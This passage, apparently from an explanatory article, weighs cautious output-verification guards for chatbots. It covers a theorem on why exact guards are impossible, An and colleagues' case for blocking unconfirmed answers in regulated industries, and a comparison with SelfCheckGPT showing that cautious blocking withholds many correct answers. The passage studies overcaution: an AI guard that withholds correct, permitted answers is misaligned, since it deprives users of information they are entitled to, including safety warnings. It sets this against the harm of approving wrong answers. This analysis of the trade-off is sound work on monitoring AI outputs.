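They also connect this objection to the theorem. If any permitted answer might be the one that prevents harm, a guard that guarantees safety must pass every permitted answer as well as block every forbidden one. It would have to be exact, which is impossible for an undecidable policy if the model can produce any text. But they acknowledge that a narrower guarantee could be enough, because several answers may contain the same warning and the guard needs to pass only one of them. The theorem also doesn't rule out that the infinitely many permitted texts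 a cautious guard blocks are all useless.

An and colleagues defend cautious blocking for regulated industries because a chatbot that wrongly offers customers interest-free credit can do so thousands of times, whereas an unconfirmed answer can go back to the model for revision or to an employee. In a test on six businesses' policies, giving the solver's findings to a model raised the share of confirmed answers from 9% to 46% in three rounds. The same system judged the revised answers, so some confirmed answers may be wrong. In another test, with up to ten rounds of revision, the system approved answers to only 1 of 14 questions that the documents couldn't answer, while the other methods approved answers to between 9 and 14.

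Whether this caution is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of error does. In the test of 1,689 decisions, SelfCheckGPT approved 976 of the 1,131 correct answers, but also 118 of the 558 wrong ones. If 5% of a company's answers were wrong and each system kept its error rates from the test, then for every 1,000 answers, Amazon's system would stop about 10 more wrong answers than SelfCheckGPT and withhold about 680 more correct ones. Amazon's system would be the better choice only if approving a wrong answer did at least 70 times as much harm as rejecting a correct one.

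A bank's mistaken loan offer might do that much damage. The shop's wrong returns period would not, since the mistake costs $60 and an employee's time costs $3. Withholding a true warning about the kettle's handle could do more harm than releasing a false one.
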